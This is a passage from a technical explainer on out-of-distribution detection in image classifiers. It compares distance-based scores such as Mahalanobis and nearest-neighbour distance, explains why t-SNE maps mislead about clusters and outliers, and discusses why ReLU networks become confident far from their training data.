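The result is equivalent to a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the features fit the best class with how well they fit the training data as a whole. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%, just above softmax confidence at 80%. The relative distance was also steadier during training. In a network that classified genetic sequences, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66% to 53% as training accuracy approached 100%, while the relative distance's AUROC rose and then levelled off.

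The subtraction has a drawback, as the two-feature example shows. With equally many 3s and 5s, the overall mean is (0, 0). The distance between the class means adds 16 to the variance of the first feature, so Σ₀ has entries 17 and 0.25.

| Point | Distance to nearest class | Distance to all training data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 3s | 0 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| A | 144 | 144.94 | −0.94 |
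| B | 0.41 | 0.88 | −0.47 |
| C | 16 | 0 | 16 |

About 95% of familiar inputs score below 2.8. With that as the threshold, the detector rejects C but accepts A and B. A scores the same as a typical 3 because the second feature varies as much within each class as it does overall, so the subtraction removes everything that was odd about A. If the network had the 254 extra features, their contributions would cancel too, and C would still stand out with a score of 16.

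Ren and colleagues conjecture that the directions they cancel hold features common to familiar and unfamiliar images. Where that is true, cancelling them removes noise, but for an input like A it removes the only evidence that the input is unfamiliar. Which distance works better therefore depends on how the unfamiliar inputs differ, which a detector's designer usually does not know. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing this helps. They used the unfamiliar images to help choose which directions to keep, and this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average. But in a vision transformer, the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

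### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption and compare a new input with the training images directly:

1. Divide every training feature vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1, and store them.
2. Do the same to the new input's features.
3. Compute the ordinary distance from the new input to every stored vector and sort the distances.
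4. Use the k-th smallest as the OOD score.

OOD score = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖, where u = z/‖z‖ and u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest stored vector

A k above 1 prevents a single stray training image from making its surroundings look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, after trying values from 1 to 5,000. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), the user sets the threshold by choosing the share of familiar inputs to reject, computing the k-th neighbour distance for each point in a reference set and sorting the distances in ascending order. With 10,000 reference points and a 5% rejection rate, the threshold is the 9,500th distance. The only remaining assumption is that unfamiliar inputs fall where training features are sparse.

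After the division by length, only direction matters. About 95% of the 3s in the example point within 16° of their class mean. A points 56° away from that mean, so the detector rejects A, while B is only 3° away and passes. C has no direction because its length is zero, and inputs close to C can get almost any result. For example, features of (0, 0.1) become (0, 1), at right angles to both classes, while features of (0.1, 0) become (1, 0), in the middle of the 3s, although their squared Mahalanobis distance before the division was 15.2.

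Sun and colleagues justify dropping the Gaussian assumption with a statistical test that rejected normality for the features of each class. This is weak evidence on its own, because with thousands of images a test can reject normality over deviations too small to affect detection. Their detection results are more informative. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets was 29% for nearest neighbours, 38% for Mahalanobis distance and 58% for softmax confidence. But Mahalanobis distance did better than nearest neighbours on house numbers (9% against 28%) and much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%).

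### A Gaussian density for each class

Between the shared covariance and no assumption about shape at all lies a compromise, a separate Gaussian for each class. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use it on networks whose training they constrain to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. The density of the features is

q(z) = sum over classes of q(z | c) q(c)

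where q(c) is the share of training images in class c and q(z | c) is a Gaussian with that class's own mean and covariance Σ_c. A low density is the warning, and the threshold is again the level that 95% of familiar inputs exceed.

With separate covariances, distance alone is no longer enough, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains. The logarithm of a Gaussian density with n features is

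log q(z | c) = −½ [D_c(z) + log det Σ_c + n log 2π]

where D_c(z) now uses Σ_c. If all classes share a covariance, the determinant is the same for each and can be ignored. If the 5s were twice as wide as the 3s in both directions, an image with a squared distance of 4 from each class would have a density four times lower under the 5s, because a wider Gaussian spreads the same total probability over a larger area. In the original example the covariances are equal, so the density and the Mahalanobis score agree. The density is about 0.13 at B, 0.0001 at C and 10⁻³² at A, and 95% of familiar inputs exceed roughly 0.008.

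Using a separate covariance for each class can fit the clusters better, but it needs more data. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, while a ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a covariance estimated from one class has zero variance in some directions and cannot be inverted. Pooling all 50,000 images normally avoids this problem, which is a practical reason to share one covariance even when the classes differ in shape.

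### The length of the feature vector

The simplest score ignores the clusters and uses only the distance from the origin:

S(z) = ‖z‖

Here a small value is a warning that the input may be out-of-distribution. According to *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024), familiar images activate a network strongly because it learned its features from them, and unfamiliar images lack those features. However, unrecognisable or deliberately manipulated images can activate the same filters, according to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022).

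In the example, 95% of familiar inputs have a length above about 2.4. The detector therefore rejects C, which has length 0, but accepts B, at 3.5, and A, at 7.2. It ranks A as more familiar than a typical 3 because A is longer. Length is useful only if unfamiliar inputs are shorter than familiar ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether unfamiliar images produce weaker activations than familiar ones. *DAVIS* (2026) reports higher average activations for familiar images in most feature dimensions. Responding to earlier studies, Müller and Hein argue that the pattern does not hold generally and that those studies mostly used simple networks trained for a very long time.

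Müller and Hein also found that short features can cause the opposite error in the Mahalanobis score. In the SwinV2 network, inputs with short features got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Müller and Hein attribute this to differences in average feature length between classes. Many unfamiliar images had short features and were therefore accepted as familiar, including images of a single colour, which activate the network only weakly.

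Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. On NINCO, a set of unfamiliar photographs for ImageNet classifiers, this reduced the network's FPR95 from 58% to 31%. Before the change, the detector accepted at least a tenth of the images in 10 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, and afterwards it did so in none. Keeping length therefore evidently hurt detection more than it helped in this network, although features like (0.1, 0) show that discarding it can also remove a useful warning.

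### Two scores based on neural collapse

Liu and Qin turn their reasoning about neural collapse into a score that combines direction and length. With μ for the overall training mean and w_c for the output weights of the predicted class, it is

S(z) = cos(w_c, z − μ) ‖w_c‖ + α‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute values and α sets how much length counts. A low value is the warning. Multiplying the cosine by the length of w_c allows a wider range of directions for classes with larger weights, which tend to have larger decision regions. The score requires no covariance and no stored images, so it costs little more than softmax confidence. Liu and Qin choose α from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1, using images of random pixels in place of real unfamiliar ones.

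With α at 0.1, B and a typical 3 in the example both score 4.4. A scores 3.2 because its poor alignment lowers the score more than its great length raises it. If α were above about 0.3, A would score higher than a typical 3. C has no direction, so its alignment can't be calculated, but an input close to the origin and at right angles to the weights would score near zero.

MahaVar, the detector of Kim and Yoon, uses the distances to all the classes. A familiar input is close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. Unfamiliar inputs tend to have more even distances. Written so that a high value is the warning, the score is

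OOD score = min over classes of D_c(u) − α Var_c[D_c(u)]

where u is again the feature vector divided by its length and Var_c is the variance across classes.

With only two classes, the variance of the original squared distances is the square of the log-odds, which is 1,024 for both A and a typical 3. Without the division, the variance would just add the network's confidence back into the score. After the division, A's large second feature leaves less of the fixed length for the first. With class means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and, for simplicity, ordinary squared distance, the variance is 4 for a typical 3, 3.99 for B and only 1.23 for A.

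Kim and Yoon prove a general version of this. If the class means form the evenly spaced frame of neural collapse, and familiar features stay within the space those means span, then no unfamiliar input has a higher variance than a familiar one, and any that lies partly outside that space has a lower variance. The proof doesn't guarantee a lower variance for unfamiliar inputs inside the space, and nearly all of B's length lies inside it.

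Adding the variance improves detection only modestly. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, it raised the AUROC from 87.8% for the length-normalised Mahalanobis score to 88.6%, and the variance alone reached only 60%. Performance also depends on the weight α. For a ResNet-50, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 93% to 89%. Kim and Yoon tuned α on validation images from a collection that also supplies one of their five test sets.

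### What changes when the clusters tighten?

None of these scores rejects B. But B is not exactly at the class mean, so a tighter cluster might leave it outside. Suppose that further training halves every training image's distance from its class mean, which divides the covariance by four, while the class means stay where they are. What happens to B's Mahalanobis score depends on which other inputs move:

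| Change | B's features | B's squared distance | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tightening | (3.5, 0.2) | 0.41 | 5.99 |
| New 3s tighten, B stays put | (3.5, 0.2) | 1.64 | 5.99 |
| New 3s tighten, B moves in with them | (3.75, 0.1) | 0.41 | 5.99 |
| Only the training images tighten | (3.5, 0.2) | 1.64 | 23.97 |

If B stays where it is, its distance rises, but not nearly enough for the detector to reject it. The clusters would have to shrink to about a quarter of their original width for that to happen. If the network instead pulls B towards the mean along with the 3s, B's score stays the same however tight the cluster becomes.

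The last row could happen in practice, since Hui and colleagues found a network whose training features collapsed while its test features did not. New 3s then lie as far out as before, but the detector measures their distance in a smaller unit. Their squared distances and B's all quadruple, so the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs stays the same. But a detector that kept the threshold of 5.99 would reject 47% of new 3s.

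Tightening the clusters helps more with inputs that lie between them. In the version of the network with 254 extra features, C's average squared distance was 270, below the threshold of 294. If the clusters tighten while C stays between them and its other features shrink as much as those of other images, the average rises to 64 + 254 = 318. The detector then rejects about six in seven such images instead of one in seven.

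NC1 falls from 0.031 to 0.008 in all these two-feature cases, so it does not distinguish unfamiliar inputs that stayed in place from ones that moved inward with the familiar inputs. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested a loss term that encourages tight clusters on a CIFAR-10 network, with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. Classification accuracy improved, but the average AUROC fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. Uniform tightening around fixed means would not lower the AUROC if the unfamiliar inputs stayed in place, so something else must have changed too. Ray attributes the drop to the extra loss also reducing the margins between classes and distorting the covariance.

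## What can a t-SNE picture show about unfamiliar inputs?

People can't view a 256-dimensional latent space directly, so papers on OOD detection often show it in two dimensions, usually with a t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) plot. *A Unified Approach Towards Active Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), for example, includes two such plots of CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar images from Tiny ImageNet. In the first plot, the unfamiliar images are scattered across the latent space. In the second, made after the features were adjusted, they lie mostly apart from the known classes. This separation looks useful for a detector, but judging whether it is requires knowing how t-SNE positions the points.

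### How t-SNE makes a map

The method comes from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), whose paper is called *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It takes the feature vectors z of n images, without their labels, and gives each image a position y in the plane:

1. Centre a Gaussian of width σᵢ on each image i and turn distances into neighbour probabilities:

   p(j|i) = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / sum over k ≠ i of exp(−‖zᵢ − zₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

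2. Average the two directions, so that each pair has one value: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.
3. Measure similarity in the plane with a Student-t curve: qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹, divided by the sum of the same expression over all pairs.
4. Move the points to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum over pairs of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

The user sets a single number, the perplexity, which is 2 raised to the entropy, in bits, of an image's neighbour probabilities. It acts as an effective number of neighbours and is typically between 5 and 50. The algorithm searches for the width σᵢ that gives each image this perplexity, so images in sparse regions get wider Gaussians.

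The divergence penalises placing neighbours far apart much more than placing distant images close together. If two neighbours have p = 0.01 but q = 0.0001, the map has placed them too far apart, and the pair adds 0.01 × ln 100 = 0.046 to the divergence. If the two values are swapped, the map has placed distant images close together, but the pair's own term is almost zero. This error raises the divergence only indirectly, because the q values sum to one and a large q for this pair leaves less for real neighbours.

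The Student-t curve compensates for the lack of room in the plane. Eleven points can all be equally far from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can in the plane. Under a Gaussian curve exp(−d²), the similarity of two points falls to about 0.0001 at a distance of 3, while the Student-t curve reaches the same value only at a distance of 90. Moderately distant images therefore end up much further apart on the map, which helps create the wide empty spaces typical of these plots.

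t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods well. From the pixels of 6,000 MNIST digits, it produced a map that separated the ten classes almost perfectly. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest point had an error rate of 5.1% on a variant of this map, compared with 5.8% on the pixels themselves. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, show that the early phase of the algorithm recovers well-separated clusters, although Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, note that such proofs assume settings unlike those in common use. Because t-SNE can produce ten neat clusters from raw pixels without a neural network, similar clusters on a plot of a digit network's features are weak evidence that the network has separated the classes.

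### Why sizes, gaps and outliers do not survive

Suppose that an image has only three others to compare itself with. The table gives its neighbour probabilities in four situations, always at a perplexity of 1.72:

| Situation | Distances to the other images | Width σ | Neighbour probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 81%, 18%, 1% |
| All distances ten times larger | 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 81%, 18%, 1% |
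| 100 added to each squared distance | 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 | 1 | 81%, 18%, 1% |
| A remote image | 101, 102, 103 | 7.7 | 82%, 15%, 3% |

The later steps use only these probabilities, so whatever the probabilities omit cannot appear on the map.

t-SNE plots don't preserve cluster size, because t-SNE uses a wider Gaussian for points in more dispersed clusters. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, Distill, 2016) shows two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, that appear about the same size in the plot. A t-SNE plot therefore can't show whether a network's clusters are tight enough for a low NC1.

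The gaps between clusters are unreliable partly because t-SNE measures similarity in the original space with a Gaussian, which falls quickly with distance. Once two clusters are many widths apart, their images have almost no probability of being neighbours, and moving the clusters further apart changes almost nothing. Wattenberg and colleagues tried three clusters in which one pair was five times as far apart as another. With 50 points per cluster, a perplexity of 50 showed the difference, but lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed it. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, report that practitioners still frequently use the plots to study relationships between clusters. For a collapsed digit network the gaps are bound to mislead, because its ten class means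 are all equally far apart, and a plane can hold at most three points with that property.

The third row of the table shows a less obvious problem. Before the constant is added, the furthest image is three times as far away as the nearest, and afterwards it is only 4% further, yet the probabilities stay the same because the constant multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, build their main theorem on this. They measure cluster strength with the silhouette score, which for one point is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. An average score near 1 means strong clusters, and 0 means minimal separation. They prove that for any clustered dataset and any chosen fraction, however small, there is another dataset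 with that fraction of the original's silhouette score and exactly the same possible final t-SNE maps, so even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with hardly any clustering.

The exact construction may need almost as many dimensions as there are images, more than the digit network's 256 features provide. But something similar happens with ordinary data. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more similar as the dimensions increased, while the map changed little. This makes the plots weaker evidence of class separation, but it matters less for some detectors. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change their order, so a score based on the plain distance to the k-th nearest neighbour would have the same AUROC on both datasets.

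t-SNE distorts the distances of outliers even more. The remote image in the last row is over a hundred times as far from its nearest neighbour as the first image was, but its probabilities are almost the same. However remote an image is, its probabilities p(j|i) sum to one, so its pᵢⱼ values sum to at least 1/(2n). If the map put the image far from everything else, its q values would fall towards zero while its p values stayed the same, and the difference would pull the point back in. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in the final map of a large dataset, the gap between one point and the rest cannot exceed about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice, the ratio of gap to diameter seldom exceeded 0.2. They also plotted 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other records, whereas principal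 component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance, kept most of them apart. They conclude that t-SNE is unsuitable for outlier detection.

Their theorem concerns a single outlier. A thousand similar letters can be each other's neighbours and form a separate cluster, but with only ten letters and a perplexity of 30, each letter has just nine others like it, so many of its neighbours must be digits. The number of letters on the plot therefore affects whether they look separate, whereas a detector usually has to assess each letter alone.

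### Separation that a threshold cannot use

Another demonstration by Wattenberg and colleagues shows that a clearly separated cluster in a t-SNE map can be useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They sampled two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with one group 50 times as tightly packed as the other. At a perplexity of 50, the map showed the wide group as a ring around the tight one.

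Suppose the ring were made up of 3s and the group in the middle were letters. A reader could draw a line between them on the map, but a detector based on distance to the class mean would give the letters lower OOD scores than almost all the 3s, for an AUROC close to 0%. A nearest-neighbour score would tend to make the same mistake. If each feature of the 3s has a standard deviation of 1, two 3s are typically about 10 apart, while a letter at the centre is only about 7 from a typical 3. Rejecting inputs too close to the mean would catch these letters, but nobody would have a reason to choose that rule before seeing them.

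The example is artificial, but the SwinV2 classifier that Müller and Hein tested did assign single-colour images small Mahalanobis distances. A t-SNE plot might well have shown those images as a separate cluster, because they resemble each other.

### Overlap that is absent from the full space

The opposite error affects inputs that lie between classes, like point C in the earlier two-feature example. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) took data from two overlapping Gaussian clusters and moved an extra point in a straight line from one centre to the other. They kept the rest of the map fixed and recorded where the point landed on it. Near the halfway mark, moving the point another 1% of the distance made it jump from one cluster on the map to the other. An image like C, which the Mahalanobis score rejects, could therefore appear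 among the 3s or the 5s rather than in the gap.

Liu and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the features that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave to CIFAR-10 test images and photographs of textures. Some of the textures landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and automobiles. In the original feature space, these textures resembled both CIFAR-10 images and other textures, so they were less typical of those classes than they appeared on the map. To find them, Liu and colleagues measured how far each point on the map moved after a moderate change to its features. This measure separated the misplaced textures from the CIFAR-10 images with an average AUROC of 75% over the three clusters. The two groups therefore differed in a detectable way that the map didn't show, but many of the textures were still hard to tell from familiar images by this measure.

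t-SNE can also miss small differences because it starts from ordinary Euclidean distances. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 among digits, and a letter is 0.1 from the mean. This adds only 0.01 to the letter's squared Euclidean distance but 100 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for nearest-neighbour scores. It also says that Mahalanobis distance can fail in the common version that adds a constant to every variance to make the covariance easier to invert. With a constant of 1, the feature would add about 0.01 to the letter's squared Mahalanobis distance instead of 100.

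Unfamiliar images can also change how the known classes look on the map. Bergam and colleagues added one point at the mean of 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The added point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. Unfamiliar images with features near the centre of the latent space could plausibly have a similar effect, making well-separated classes look poorly separated.

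### The Generalized ODIN plots

Some plots use colour to show the detector's score. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, changed a classifier's output layer so that each logit is a quotient, hₖ/g. In the version they plotted, hₖ is an ordinary class score, a weighted sum of the features, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same features. hₖ is meant to behave like the probability that an input is familiar and belongs to class k, and g like the probability that it is familiar. An unfamiliar image might have a low hₖ of 0.09 and a low g of 0.1, but their quotient would be 0.9. Hsu and colleagues therefore use the largest hₖ, or g alone, as the detection score, and treat a low score as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

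In their supplement, Hsu and colleagues show a t-SNE map of a ResNet-34's last-hidden-layer features for CIFAR-10 images and resized ImageNet photographs. They repeat the map five times, coloured by image source, CIFAR-10 class, h, g and the logits. They point out that the unfamiliar ImageNet images have high logits, while high values of h and g are concentrated in the clusters of the known classes.

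The colours are more informative than the positions because they come from the network rather than the map. The supplement gives AUROCs for this pair of datasets, averaged over three training runs. They are 96.9% for h and 95.5% for g, against 87.3% for the softmax confidence of an ordinary ResNet-34. These figures support the claim that h and g detect the unfamiliar photographs well. There is no AUROC for the modified network's logits, and the colours can't replace one because Hsu and colleagues rescaled each score separately to run from zero to one. An unfamiliar image with a high logit is a problem only if familiar images do not have higher ones.

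They also take the plots to show that familiar images score higher in dense regions than in sparse regions near the unfamiliar images. This is harder to accept, because t-SNE evens out differences in density. A more direct check would be to compare each image's score with the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the full feature space.

The result also does not hold for every set of known classes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and the same resized photographs as the unfamiliar data, g had an AUROC of 50.1%, which is chance level, and h had one of 76.6%, barely above the 75.1% of softmax confidence.

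### A procedure for digits and letters

de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, recommend using two-dimensional maps to generate hypotheses and then testing those separately. For the MNIST network and notMNIST letters, this could work as follows:

1. Record the 256 features of about 2,000 MNIST test digits and 2,000 letters. Add some USPS digits as a control. If they form an island too, the letters' island may reflect a difference in appearance and not a new class.
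2. Run t-SNE on all the images together. It has no formula for adding a new image to an existing map, so positions on two separate maps are not comparable. Repeat the run with 200 letters and then 20, to see whether their island depends on their number.
3. Vary the random seed and the perplexity. Wattenberg and colleagues found apparent clusters in pure noise at a perplexity of 2, and a knotted loop gave different shapes on different runs at that value but matching ones at 50. Liu and colleagues advise raising the perplexity until most of the small spurious clusters disappear, but not much further, since very high values can merge real ones.
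4. Compare the maps with a linear projection such as PCA, which treats every image alike and keeps remote points remote if they differ along the chosen axes.
5. Colour the points by detection score, using each score's rank so that the colours are comparable between scores, and draw histograms of the scores beside the map. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) pairs its feature plots with histograms of Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence in this way.
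6. Compute the AUROC and FPR95 of each score from the original 256 features, never from positions on the map.

The linear projection can hide the separation between clusters. Li and Mossel plot ten clusters with equally spaced centres, as in a collapsed digit network, and show that t-SNE separates them where PCA fails. The ten centres vary equally in nine dimensions, so two axes can show only two-ninths of that variation. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead projects onto the output weights of two classes and the main directions of the unfamiliar features. In its plots, CIFAR-10 features lie mostly along the weights and unfamiliar ones almost entirely along the other directions. Choosing an axis to suit the unfamiliar images makes a difference more likely to appear, so for the digit network it would be safer to choose the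 axis using half of the letters and plot the other half. A digit network with only two features in its last hidden layer needs no projection, but its latent space may differ from that of the 256-feature network.

If the map and the AUROC conflict, the AUROC is the better guide to how well that score detects letters, but another score might do better. A low AUROC when the letters form a distinct island on the map is a reason to try a different score. If the letters mix with the digits on every map and several different scores stay near chance, overlapping features are the more likely explanation, although the letters and digits could still differ in a way that none of those scores measures.

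## When does a confident error come from the output layer, and when from the representation?

A digit network may label a J as a 3 with 99% confidence because its output layer extrapolates to a representation far from those of the training digits, or because its hidden layers represent the J much like a 3. A distance-based score can detect the first kind of error but not the second, so how much class separation can help depends on which kind is more common.

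### Four kinds of confident answer

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) gives three main reasons why softmax confidence fails to identify unfamiliar inputs. The table adds a fourth case, in which the confidence is not an error.

| Case | Where the features lie | Can another score on the same features help? |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Far from every cluster, deep inside one class's decision region | Yes |
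| Ambiguity among known classes | Outside the clusters, with a confidence that ambiguous familiar inputs also get | Often |
| Feature overlap | Among the features of a known class | No |
| Correct label despite covariate shift | Inside or outside the clusters | There is no wrong label to catch |

In the earlier two-feature example, point A is an extrapolation error and point B is feature overlap. Ambiguity instead changes the confidence of familiar inputs. About 95% of the 3s in the example had log-odds above 19. Suppose one familiar image in ten were a smudge that could be a 3 or a 5, with log-odds between −10 and 10. A softmax threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would then have to accept half of the smudges, so it would drop below 10. An unfamiliar image at (1.5, 3) has log-odds of 12, so it would fail the old threshold but pass the new one. Distance still distinguishes it from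 the smudges, because with the original covariance its squared distance to the 3s is 42, compared with 16 for a smudge halfway between the class means.

Pearce and colleagues cite an experiment that shows this effect, in which Mukhoti and colleagues added artificial digits with conflicting labels to MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST clothing as the unfamiliar data. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 84%, while a score based on feature density reached 99.8%. On ordinary MNIST, Pearce and colleagues got about 94% from softmax confidence. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the ambiguous digits plausibly account for much of the drop from 94% to 84%.

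Pearce and colleagues found a clear case of feature overlap when they trained a network on three Fashion-MNIST classes, including ankle boots, and then showed it MNIST digits. It consistently labelled the digits as ankle boots with high confidence. In the examples they plot, the feature vectors ranged in length from 5.6 to 11.8 for the digits and from 5.9 to 11.3 for the clothing. When they trained on a different set of three classes, confidence was as low as 60% for some digits. Overlap therefore depends on the known classes as well as the unfamiliar input, partly because training doesn't push a network to keep differences that don't help it tell the known classes apart.

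Li and colleagues call the resulting errors irreducible, because an unfamiliar input can produce ordinary features. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves a related limit for cases where the inputs themselves may overlap, such as a capital I that is identical to a handwritten 1. It shows that, for two common kinds of detector and a single known class, no learning algorithm can then be relied on to approach the best available detector. Feature overlap is a broader problem, since a network can give the same features to a boot and a digit that nobody would confuse.

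### When the confidence is deserved

A network trained on MNIST may correctly label a 3 from the USPS collection with 99% confidence. If the image's features lie a little outside the cluster of MNIST 3s, a distance-based score could still reject it.

Detectors can mistake a change in a known class's appearance for a new class. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors on ImageNet classifiers, using corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of the known classes. All seven rejected significantly more correctly classified images from these sets than from ordinary ImageNet. None could reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting a large share of correctly classified images whose appearance had changed.

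A detector may be right to reject an image from a known class. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a change in appearance can make the classification task ill-posed, and that discarding the prediction is then the best response. For example, an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so no network could determine which digit was meant. Confidence is therefore an error only when the label is wrong, and a test that counts every changed image as unfamiliar doesn't check whether it is.

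### Why scaling an image makes a network certain

The best-known argument that confident errors come from the output layer is the theorem by Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks. In these networks, each neuron outputs its weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between the two states, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The possible combinations of states divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights and constants.

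The proof takes an image x, multiplies all its pixel values by a factor α and lets α grow:

1. The scaled images αx lie on a straight line from the origin. Each region is convex, so a line that leaves it can't come back.
2. There are finitely many regions, so from some value of α onwards the line stays in one of them.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is fₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are the region's weights and constant for that class.
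4. For almost every x, one class has the largest product vₖ · x. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 100%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last region already contains x, that the logits for 3 and 5 are 0.2α + 1 and 0.1α + 2, and that the other classes are negligible:

| Factor α | Logit for 3 | Logit for 5 | Network's answer |
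|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5, with 71% confidence |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 50 | 11 | 7 | 3, with 98% confidence |
| 100 | 21 | 12 | 3, with 99.99% confidence |

The constants favour the 5 and determine the answer when α is small. But they do not grow with α, so as α increases, the network comes to predict the other digit with near certainty.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights vₖ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for normally trained networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that researchers often overstate the scope of such results, which hold for ReLU networks. Many newer networks include layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread for each input. According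 to *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025), a single such layer is enough to stop outputs from growing without limit.

Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function (RBF) network instead gives the classes almost equal probabilities far from all the training data. Its logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training point, so every logit there is near zero. Both networks use the same softmax function, so the difference comes from whether the logits keep growing with distance.

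A density score can detect the inputs in the theorem. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) restates a result that, under somewhat stronger conditions on the network than the theorem's, the density of the training features at αx falls to zero as α grows. In the two-feature example, moving a typical 3 from (4, 0) to (40, 0) raises its log-odds from 32 to 320, but also raises its squared Mahalanobis distance from 0 to 1,296.

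### Do real images get that far?

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be scaled indefinitely. They tested how much scaling their networks needed by multiplying random noise until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, each network still gave over 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

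Valid images can therefore trigger the same overconfidence, but these images are unusual. Scaling uniform noise by 28 and then clipping it sets about 96% of the values to their maximum, which leaves an almost white image. The MNIST network easily detected noise without scaling, with a mean confidence of 46% on smoothed noise images and an AUROC of 99.8%. Handwritten letters from EMNIST, which have the same range of pixel values as the digits, were much harder to detect, with a mean confidence of 82% and an AUROC of 88%.

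A second experiment suggests that the letters are a different problem. Hein and colleagues retrained the network with extra noise images and a penalty for confidence on them, using the variation of each image that produced the highest confidence they could find. For MNIST, the median scaling factor rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, and mean confidence on noise fell to 10%, which means the network rated all ten digits equally likely. On letters, however, the AUROC rose only from 88% to 91%. Training had removed nearly all the confidence in one kind of empty region, but most of the letters that had received digit-like confidence still did. These letters may lie in other empty regions or among the digits' features, and softmax confidence alone can't show which.

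Scaling matters more when an input has no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to forecasts in which time is one of the inputs. Its experiments show that predictions can reach their limiting behaviour just a few years after the last data point, well within the range that doctors might ask about.

### Why predictions can also drift towards a constant

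Unfamiliar inputs can also make a network less confident. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often move towards a fixed value as inputs become more unfamiliar. This value, which they call the optimal constant solution, is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, which is about 10% per digit for a digit network.

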